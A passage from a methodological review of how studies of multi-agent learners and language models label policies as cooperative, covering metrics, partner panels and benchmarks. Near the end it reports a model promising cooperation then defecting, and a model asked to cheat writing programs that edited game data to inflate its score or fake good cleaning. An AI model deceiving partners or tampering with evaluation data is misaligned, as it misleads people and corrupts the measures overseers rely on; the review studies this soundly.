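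In the 2017 experiments of Leibo and colleagues, more patient learners (those with higher discount factors) defected more in both Gathering and Wolfpack, although patience makes cooperation easier to sustain in Garrido-Merchán's calculation. Leibo and colleagues suggest that patient players in Gathering place more value on removing a rival because the benefit comes later. Their networks also had no built-in memory of earlier steps, which left little room for lasting threats like grim trigger. Patience may therefore promote cooperation if players can remember earlier steps, and otherwise promote conflict.

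### Cooperation rates for pairs

Another approach is to measure pairs instead of individual policies. Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games*, study two players whose moves switch them between a richer and a poorer version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. For strategies X and Y, the cooperation rate is:

rate(X, Y) = p(CC) + ½ · [p(CD) + p(DC)]

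Here p(CC) is the discounted share of rounds in which both cooperate, and p(CD) and p(DC) are the shares in which only one does. The rate is the same for both members of the pair. In Patra and colleagues' main analysis, every player chooses its first move at random, and the discount factor is 0.9. With those settings, the formula gives the following rates for four simple strategies.

| Strategy | With a partner that always cooperates | With a partner that always defects | With tit-for-tat |
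|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Cooperate at random half the time | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Always defect | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Tit-for-tat ranks above the random strategy when the partner cooperates and below it when the partner defects. The measure and the game are the same in both cases, so the single scale clearly fails to order these two strategies. Unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection remain at the top and bottom, so a scale can still have reliable ends even if the policies between them have no fixed order.

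The rate also does not show which player cooperates. An unconditional cooperator paired with a defector has a rate of 0.50, and so, on average, do two tit-for-tat players whose first moves are random. Depending on those moves, the tit-for-tat players cooperate forever, defect forever or take turns exploiting each other. If both start by cooperating, as tit-for-tat usually does, their rate is 1.

Patra and colleagues also give each strategy a single number, its cooperation rate when paired with a copy of itself. This suits their models, in which everyone in a population usually plays the same strategy. As a general measure of cooperativeness, it would give tit-for-tat and the random strategy the same score.

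Bayesian tit-for-tat is an extreme example of a strategy that depends on the partner. It uses the partner's moves to estimate how likely the partner is to cooperate in each situation, then plays that inferred strategy itself, so it has hardly any level of cooperation of its own to measure.

### Reporting several metrics

The most common remedy is to report several numbers. Perolat and colleagues use efficiency, sustainability, peace and equality. Equality is based on the differences between every pair of players' returns:

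E = 1 − [Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|] / [2N · Σᵢ Rᵢ]

Suppose one of twelve players holds a territory and collects 100 apples, while the other eleven collect 20 each. Equality is then about 0.77, compared with 1 for an even division. Sustainability might still be high in such a group, so equality is needed to detect the uneven division.

However, each added measure makes it harder to rank policies without choosing weights. If four measures were unrelated and had no ties, one of two randomly chosen policies would beat the other on all four only one-eighth of the time. Real measures are often related, so the true proportion is probably higher. These four also describe groups, so they can show that a group is unequal, but a researcher has to look at individual players to find out who is excluding whom.

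### Testing against fixed partners

For reciprocators, playing each policy with the same set of partners is more informative. Lerer and Peysakhovich did this on a small scale in their Coins tournament. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) offers a larger set of partners for Cleanup, including altruists, free-riders, turn-takers and reciprocators.

Each kind of partner calls for different behaviour. With three free-riders, the tested players can do well by all cleaning at the same time, so that more apples grow than the free-riders can eat before the cleaners return. Players that concentrate on punishing the free-riders may earn low rewards, because the free-riders will never clean.

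One test in the 2021 suite uses "suspicious" reciprocators, which help only while enough of the tested players are cleaning. If the tested players take turns and leave a gap between shifts, the reciprocators may stop, and two players must return to the river to get them to help again. Turn-taking works well with other turn-takers but can fail with these reciprocators, so even two cooperative policies may work poorly together.

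A high reward in these tests does not show that a policy is cooperative. According to the 2021 paper, the right choice when the partners are altruists who keep the river clean is to eat apples and leave the cleaning to them, which is free-riding by most definitions. Another of its tests detects both free-riders and players that are too altruistic. Researchers who want to label policies should therefore record each policy's own reward, what it does with each partner, and how that partner fares.

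The results of testing a policy against a panel of partners will still depend on which partners the researchers include. A panel without a partner that defects once and then cooperates cannot distinguish grim trigger from tit-for-tat, and no panel can contain every possible partner. But other laboratories can inspect the choice of partners and repeat the test with the same ones. Researchers can also describe how a policy responds to these partners without deciding whether retaliation counts as cooperation.

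### Using a scale for a stated purpose

Many experiments need only one number, which a narrow scale can supply. Leibo and colleagues call their Gathering metric "aggressiveness" and their Wolfpack metric the "lone-wolf capture rate". These terms are narrower than "cooperativeness" and remain accurate even when the behaviour turns out to help the group.

A researcher's purpose can also determine which measure matters. A researcher who wants to know whether a fishery will survive could rank policies by the stock they leave, and the armed player in the territory experiment would come out ahead. A researcher interested in fair access would rank that player last. The two rankings are compatible if each is labelled with what it measures, but they conflict if both are reported as measures of how cooperative the player is.

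## What the labels allow researchers to claim about agents

A phrase such as "lone-wolf capture rate" commits a researcher to very little, but published conclusions usually go further. Researchers have concluded that a game is a social dilemma, that a trait makes learners defect, that an agent is disposed to cooperate, or that language models cooperate. These claims all depend, in different ways, on how the researchers labelled policies.

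### That a game is a social dilemma

Judging by its rules, Externality Mushrooms looks like a social dilemma. Five players walk around a map eating mushrooms, and the colour of each mushroom determines who gets the reward.

| Mushroom | Reward to the eater | Reward to each other player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Green | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Blue | 0 | 0.75 | 3 |

Willis and colleagues say that red mushrooms represent self-interest, green ones prosociality and blue ones altruism. A fourth kind, orange, destroys red mushrooms and serves as a punishment. Judging by the table, a selfish player should eat only red mushrooms.

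The table leaves out regrowth. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. A player that eats a green mushroom gets another 0.4 each time anyone eats one of the green mushrooms that grow as a result. Later red mushrooms reward a player only if it eats them itself. Choosing green over red gives a player 0.6 less immediately, but it gains 0.8 once anyone has eaten two extra green mushrooms. Green is then the better choice, ignoring discounting and any later red mushrooms the player gives up.

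Willis and colleagues found that eating green mushrooms was the best strategy even for purely selfish players. But when five players learned together from scratch, they ate almost only red ones and earned little. The learning algorithm failed to connect eating a green mushroom with its benefit, which comes many steps later and through another player's action.

Another group, whose players joined the training one at a time, did learn to eat more green mushrooms. A player that is alone gets all 2 points from a green mushroom, but only 1 point from a red one. With two players, the eater gets 1 point from either colour. Red gives the eater an immediate advantage only when there are three or more players, and by then the learners had already experienced the benefits of green.

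For the payoff test, Willis and colleagues took their cooperators from this second group, because it had the highest total, and their defectors from learners without the gradual training. Both kinds had learned only from their own rewards, so the labels separated selfish players that had found a good strategy from selfish players that had not. Players generally did better by choosing the cooperative policy, so they had little temptation to defect. The total peaked with one defector in the group. Under reward exchange, the total fell slightly as players shared more of their rewards.

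A researcher who had seen only the red-eating group would probably have reported a social dilemma, because every player took the selfish option and earned little. Low returns among selfish learners are weak evidence of a dilemma unless someone has checked that the learners could not have earned more while still acting selfishly.

The negative result also applies only to the two kinds of policy tested. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that their players may have eaten too few blue mushrooms, which give the most reward to the group and none at first to the eater. A comparison between blue-eaters and green-eaters might still meet the conditions for a dilemma, just as the twelve-apple game met them for some pairs of policies and not others.

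### That a trait makes agents defect

Leibo and colleagues changed three settings of their learners in 2017 and tracked the behaviour metric for each game.

| Change to the learners | Beam use in Gathering | Lone captures in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor (more patience) | Rose | Rose |
| Larger store of past experience | Fell | Fell |
| Larger neural network | Rose | Fell |

Since the researchers set these values themselves, they can fairly say that the changes caused the differences in the metrics. Replacing the metrics with the word "defection" causes problems, because the claim "larger networks make agents defect" is true in Gathering but false in Wolfpack.

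If Leibo and colleagues are right that extra capacity helps agents learn whichever behaviour is harder, the larger network had the same effect in both games. The harder behaviour was labelled "defection" in Gathering and "cooperation" in Wolfpack.

The metrics may partly measure skill. This is plausible for Wolfpack, where failed attempts at joint hunting score the same as a preference for hunting alone. The wolves with small networks may have tried to cooperate and failed.

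In Gathering, the higher scores of larger networks are harder to attribute to better aim alone, because the metric counts misses as well as hits. A player needs two hits to remove a rival, which takes about ten shots if one in five hits, but only about four if one in two does. Better aim alone would therefore lower the score for the same amount of harm.

Skill can still affect the Gathering score indirectly. Firing benefits a player only if some shots land, so a player that cannot learn to aim will learn to stop firing. Its low score then reflects inability, not restraint. This fits Leibo and colleagues' explanation, but it undermines any claim that small networks make agents inherently more peaceful.

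Leibo and colleagues compared learners that kept 100,000 past steps with learners that kept a million. The learners that kept more steps fired less, which they attribute to extra experience helping a player more with dodging than with aiming. If they are right, a player's aggressiveness score fell because its rival had become harder to hit.

Researchers could separate skill from willingness with additional tests. In Gathering, they could report hits per shot, then continue training the small-network players against a rival that stands still. If those players start firing, they were peaceful earlier because their aim was poor. In Wolfpack, researchers could supply a partner that always follows the wolf being tested. If that wolf still outruns its partner and captures prey alone, calling it a defector is more justified.

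Patience has a less obvious connection with skill. Leibo and colleagues attribute its effect in Gathering to the delayed benefit of removing a rival. An apple 25 steps away is worth 78 per cent of an apple now with a discount factor of 0.99, but only 7 per cent with a factor of 0.9. In support of this explanation, they found that even patient players did not learn to attack when apples were very plentiful, since they could not have picked all the apples anyway.

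The paper gives no comparable explanation for Wolfpack, where the result is puzzling. A wolf that waits for its partner gives up a quick reward for a larger one later, so one might expect patience to encourage joint hunting. The claim that patience causes defection therefore has a plausible mechanism in only one of the two games.

Leibo and colleagues are careful about comparing their learners with people. They suggest that network size may be interpreted as cognitive capacity, but note that the learners have no internal variables directly corresponding to traits such as trust. They take their model to cover only the part of cooperation that arises from habit.

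### That an agent is disposed to cooperate

Researchers who say that an agent has a cooperative disposition are predicting how it will act in situations it has not met before. The most direct test is to give it unfamiliar partners. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* did this in 2021 for 21 games and about 85 test scenarios. Agents could train in a game without limit, but they never met the test partners beforehand and could not update their networks during the test.

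The tests compared ordinary and "prosocial" versions of three learning algorithms. Ordinary agents each learned from their own reward, while prosocial agents shared their rewards during training. In a Stag Hunt game, the prosocial versions of two algorithms earned about as much in training as the ordinary versions, but with unfamiliar partners they scored closer to an agent that moves at random. They had met only cooperators in training, so they had no defence against defectors. Prosocial agents also earned less than ordinary ones over the whole suite, although in Clean Up they were the only ones to do significantly better than random.

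The prosocial agents may still have been cooperating despite these low scores, because the main score is the tested agents' own return, and an agent that keeps cooperating with a defector will have a low return. The effect on the partners is better evidence of a disposition. On average, unfamiliar partners earned more when playing with prosocial agents, except in Chemistry and Collaborative Cooking, two groups of games in which the prosocial agents had not learned the task.

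Training on a shared reward usually produced agents that also benefited strangers, but it did not produce agents that could protect themselves. A reciprocator, whose behaviour depends on its partner, would have shown a different pattern. "Cooperative disposition" is too vague to describe either kind of agent unless the researcher also states how the agent responds to defectors.

The same suite includes a test in which copies of a single policy fill every role. In one of the Chemistry games, an algorithm called OPRE did well in training and in the other tests but badly in this one. Some of its agents had learned specialised jobs that relied on others doing the rest. Such an agent may work very well with its own team, but its usefulness depends on its teammates.

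#### When helping costs more

In *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) varied how much an agent gives up by helping. Their game has a tall agent and a short one. The tall agent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs and eat both red and yellow fruit, but it cannot tell the colours apart. The short agent can digest only yellow fruit, cannot reach the trees, and succeeds in only 30 per cent of its attempts to pick from shrubs.

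In a helping event, the short agent tries to pick a yellow fruit and fails, the tall agent picks that fruit and drops it, and the short agent picks it up and eats it. To make helping harder, the researchers put a desert between the yellow and red fruit. The tall agent can live well among the red fruit, so to help, it must cross the desert, where there is nothing to eat. The researchers made the desert up to 20 squares wide and kept some widths out of training, including some extreme ones.

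Agents whose training rewards included other-regarding preferences reduced their helping less as the desert grew. This is roughly what we would expect if training had taught the tall agent how much the other's fruit is worth. An agent that values the other's fruit half as much as its own should help as long as it loses less than half a fruit by making the detour. The desert width at which it stops helping is therefore an estimate of how much it values the other's fruit, which is more informative than a yes-or-no label.

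Another possible explanation, which Mao and colleagues anticipated, is that an agent keeps crossing the desert because it is insensitive to distance in general. They therefore propose two criteria for judging that one agent acts more morally than another. The agent must be less sensitive to cost when helping, and it must still adapt to cost in some morally neutral activity. For example, it should stop crossing the desert for fruit that is no better than what it already has. Their agents have so far differed only on the first criterion, so the case that one acts more morally than another is incomplete by this standard.

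#### New maps and new games

The Melting Pot tests do not show whether cooperation carries over to new maps. *Melting Pot 2.0* explains that the protocol assumes agents already know the game's physical setting, so that any difficulty comes from unfamiliar partners. An agent that leaves the last apple in a patch on one Harvest map may have learned a general rule about sparse patches, or just a route that happens to miss that apple. Testing the agent on a map with the patches in different places could show which it learned.

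A policy trained in one game may not be able to run in another. The 2021 Melting Pot paper notes that policies do not transfer between its games because the observations and actions can differ. A network trained on Coins has no cleaning action, so researchers cannot test whether it would clean the river in Cleanup. They can train new agents in each game with the same algorithm, but the resulting claim is about the algorithm and its reward. A language model, by contrast, can play any game described to it in text.

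### That language models cooperate

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *M3-BENCH*, tested 11 language models of the GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 generation, along with 50 people, on 24 games. The games range from a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma to Werewolf, in which some players have hidden roles. Each episode yields three separate scores:

- Behaviour: fixed rules turn the player's actions and results into statistics such as cooperation rate, payoff or wins, depending on the game.
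- Reasoning: another language model reads the explanation that the player gives for each move and rates features such as selfish motives and planning.
- Communication: a language model sorts each message into one of 15 categories, such as promises, threats and deception, and checks whether the player's actions match its words.

Their most instructive example is a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma between Kimi-K2-Thinking and GPT-5.1. Both models knew which round was the last. Kimi-K2-Thinking cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth. The table gives some of its scores out of 100.

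| Rounds | Behaviour | Prosocial motive | Self-interest | Cooperative tone | Strength of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 95 | 88 | 34 | 91 | 79 |
| 4–9 | 93 | 71 | 63 | 86 | 55 |
| 10 | 12 | 28 | 94 | 61 | 22 |

Counting moves gives a cooperation rate of 90 per cent, which would pass most thresholds. But the model's explanations became more self-interested well before it defected, and its messages stayed friendly but avoided any firm promise about the last round. In another example from the benchmark, a player promised in round nine to cooperate to the end, then defected in round ten.

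A self-interested player would defect in a known final round, because its partner has no chance to retaliate. The earlier cooperation may therefore have depended on the prospect of further rounds. Researchers could check this by hiding the length of the game. If the model then also cooperates in round ten, it would be more accurate to say that it cooperates while it expects the game to continue.

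Xie and colleagues interpret the reasoning score as a measure of the quality and consistency of the model's stated explanations, which they do not treat as a record of how it chose its moves. Three expert raters largely agreed with the judging model on a sample of 200 episodes, which supports its assessment of the text. However, the model being judged could still have written an explanation that had little to do with its choice.

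A high average score shows that a model did well by the standards of the various games, and only some of those standards concern cooperation. On the hardest level, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 78 for behaviour, 94 for reasoning and 58 for communication, while people scored 81, 78 and 85. The behaviour scores are close, but they are not cooperation rates. The games on that level include Kuhn poker, where one player's gain is the other's loss, so the players cannot both gain by cooperating.

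#### Policies that language models write

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, published in March 2026, the language model writes a Python program that chooses a player's actions, rather than playing the game itself. Ten players run copies of that program in Gathering or Cleanup. The model then receives the results and revises the program three times. Its instructions are to maximise the reward per player.

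The study judges the group by efficiency (total reward per step), equality, sustainability and peace, without defining a set of cooperative policies or a cut-off. Between revisions, the model received only the average reward in one condition, and the average reward plus the four social measures in another. These are the results for programs based on Gemini 3.1 Pro in Cleanup, where GEPA improves the instructions given to the model instead of the program.

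| Method | Efficiency | Equality | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program, no revision | 0.45 | −0.45 | 274 |
| Revised after seeing average reward | 1.79 | 0.13 | 386 |
| Revised after seeing social measures too | 2.75 | 0.54 | 433 |
| GEPA | 0.77 | −1.75 | 210 |

The programs help explain the gap. One program from the reward-only condition allowed only four of the ten players to clean, each only when waste exceeded a fixed level. A program from the other condition sent more players to the river as pollution rose. In Gathering, where the reward alone was enough to guide the revisions, Gemini's efficiency was almost identical in the two conditions (4.58 and 4.59).

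The study interprets GEPA's negative equality as a sign of free-riding. When the total return is positive, equality can be negative only if at least one player has a negative return. For example, returns of 10 and −5 give an equality of −0.5. Each cleaning action deducts a point in this version of the game, so free-riding is a reasonable interpretation. But each hit from the penalty beam deducts 50 points from its target, so a few hits could also make equality negative. Counts of cleaning actions and hits for each player would distinguish between these explanations.

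Even if some players were free-riding, they were running the same program as the players that cleaned. The program receives each player's number and can use it to assign players different jobs. "Free-rider" therefore describes a role within the program, and a label for the whole policy would also have to describe the cleaners' behavior.

A single author writes the program for every player in this setup, so no player can pursue its own interests against the others. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, a follow-up from May 2026, describes cooperation in such experiments as the result of joint optimisation rather than an equilibrium between self-interested agents. The results are good evidence that language models can write coordinated plans, but they do not show that a model would keep to such a plan if it controlled one player and could gain by leaving it.

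The follow-up also shows how much the result depends on the objective. A second AI agent redesigned the whole process, including the instructions and the feedback, to maximise either the group's efficiency or the return of the worst-off player. With Gemini in Cleanup, the two objectives led to similar efficiency (3.20 and 3.16), but equality was 0.55 under the first and 0.98 under the second. Every run with the second objective introduced an explicit fairness mechanism, usually a cleaning rota, and no run with the first did. Calling both kinds of program "cooperative" would hide the main difference between them.

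*Beyond Scalar Rewards* includes a test in which one player exploits the rest. The researcher asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for ways to cheat, and it found five. One player in Cleanup then ran a cheating program while nine ran an ordinary one. The cheating player raised its return from 104 to 1,000 points by moving itself directly onto apples. In a game with simpler opponents, it raised its return from 17 to 103 by disabling them.

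These programs altered the game's stored data, which the rules do not allow a player to do. The model wrote them on request, and the study found no such cheating when the model had ordinary instructions. Some attacks also improved the social measures. One available attack was to delete all the waste at every step, which would make a cheating player look like an outstanding cleaner. A high score on those measures is therefore evidence of cooperation only if researchers have also checked that the players followed the rules.

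### What a report needs to state

Readers can check a label only if they know how the researchers arrived at it. Five pieces of information are essential.

| Item | What to state | What readers can check |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | The formula, including whether it counts attempts or successes and over what period | Whether skill, idleness or a partner's absence could produce the score |
| Cut-offs | The values, when the researchers chose them, and how many policies fell between them | Whether a slightly different value would change the conclusion |
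| Training origin | The reward, starting policy, order of training and number of independent runs; for a language model, its version and full prompt | Whether the labelled groups differ in aims or only in what they managed to learn |
| Partners | Who they were, whether the agent had met them before, and what they earned | Whether the behaviour continues with other partners, and who benefits from it |
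| Baseline | The policies used for comparison, and the weight given to each player's return | Whether the player gained, and whether others lost |

Some of these items matter even when the label's definition does not use them. A label based on training needs no cut-off, but a behaviour metric would still show whether the two groups act differently. Papers should report returns alongside any behaviour metric, because in two SocialJax games the players with the higher cooperation score had the lower return.

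Researchers might say that larger networks defect more in Gathering. Readers could check a more specific claim, that pairs of players with larger networks, each learning from its own reward, fired more often while both were active than pairs with smaller networks did, given the same apple supply and time-out. To call this defection, the researchers would also have to state the cut-off that the larger networks crossed. To say that the players exploited their rivals, they would also have to show that the extra firing raised the shooter's return and lowered the rival's, compared with a baseline.
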